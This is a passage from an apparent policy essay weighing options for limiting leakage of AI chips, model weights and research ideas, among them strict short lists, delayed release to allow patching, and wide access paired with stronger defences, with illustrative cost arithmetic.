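|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Very low for ideas and for models on sale | Very high | Concentrates it most | Little |
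| Zero for a short list | Reasonable for weights, lower for ideas | High for a few teams | Concentrates it over the listed assets | Little |
| Delay long enough to patch | Good for a few months | Moderate | Concentrates it temporarily | Good for systems already repaired |
| Wide access, stronger defences | None intended | Low for users, high for defenders | Spreads it most | Depends on the defences |

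No prominent figure is known to argue literally for zero leakage of everything. McGuire comes closest, for chips. He wants the government to close the loophole inside the US at once, and to know about, and perhaps be able to veto, any AI chip purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars anywhere in the world. This position is coherent for chips alone, because each gap the government closes reduces the number of chips that get through.

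Applying the same strictness to every asset would waste a lot of money. Suppose a leak would cost $10 billion for one asset and $200 million for each of nine others, and k is $100 million for all ten. Holding every asset's leak risk to 0.01% would cost about $9.2 billion. Setting each risk at its own best level, 1% for the most valuable asset and 50% for the others, would cost about $2.1 billion, including expected losses.

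One option is to aim for zero leakage only on a short list of items. The Corson panel favoured strict control of a few narrow areas in 1982, and Sella Nevo's proposed sprint towards SL5 applies a similar idea to the most important model weights. Burga recommends a related approach for chips. Under the 2025 rules, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the higher limit for chips with security features, such as a way to check their approximate location. Honest buyers could still get plenty of chips, and manufacturers would have a reason to make smuggling harder.

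Keeping the list short is difficult because officials get the blame if something they removed later causes harm, but hardly anyone notices the burden of an unnecessary entry. Leicht's observation that some part of each restriction tends to survive applies here too. An automatic expiry date for each entry would help, because officials would have to justify keeping the entry.

One policy is to **delay release long enough to patch**. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos to defenders before the public, and Shafi Goldwasser supports allowing time for repairs before researchers publish details of cryptographic weaknesses. A delay reduces L, so p doesn't have to stay near zero forever. If four months of repairs cut the loss from $10 billion to $1 billion, the best p rises from 1% to 10%, and the security bill falls from about $460 million to $230 million.

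Leicht's point about officials is a serious political problem for this policy, since a delay is temporary. But if open-weight developers keep catching up, no policy will satisfy officials who demand a permanent solution. A more practical objection is that some dangers can't be fixed quickly. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but nobody can make the population immune to an unknown virus in that time.

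**Wide access with stronger defences.** Tom Uren argues for putting security ahead of secrecy. Semafor's technology editor, quoted in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, says you "can't stop software at the border" and should harden your own defences instead. Konwinski is more cautious, and rejects the idea of openness at all costs but calls for a well-funded research commons where researchers outside the big companies could work on advanced AI. These proposals would do the most to spread power and scrutiny, and better defences would help against every attacker, including those who don't need a stolen model.

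Wide access works well where defenders can use a model at least as effectively as attackers, but badly where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons. It is also the hardest choice to reverse, because a government can approve a delayed release later but cannot recall an open-weight model that proves more dangerous than expected. When officials are unsure how dangerous a new model is, a short delay is therefore usually better than immediate release, provided defenders get access in the meantime and the delay has a fixed end.
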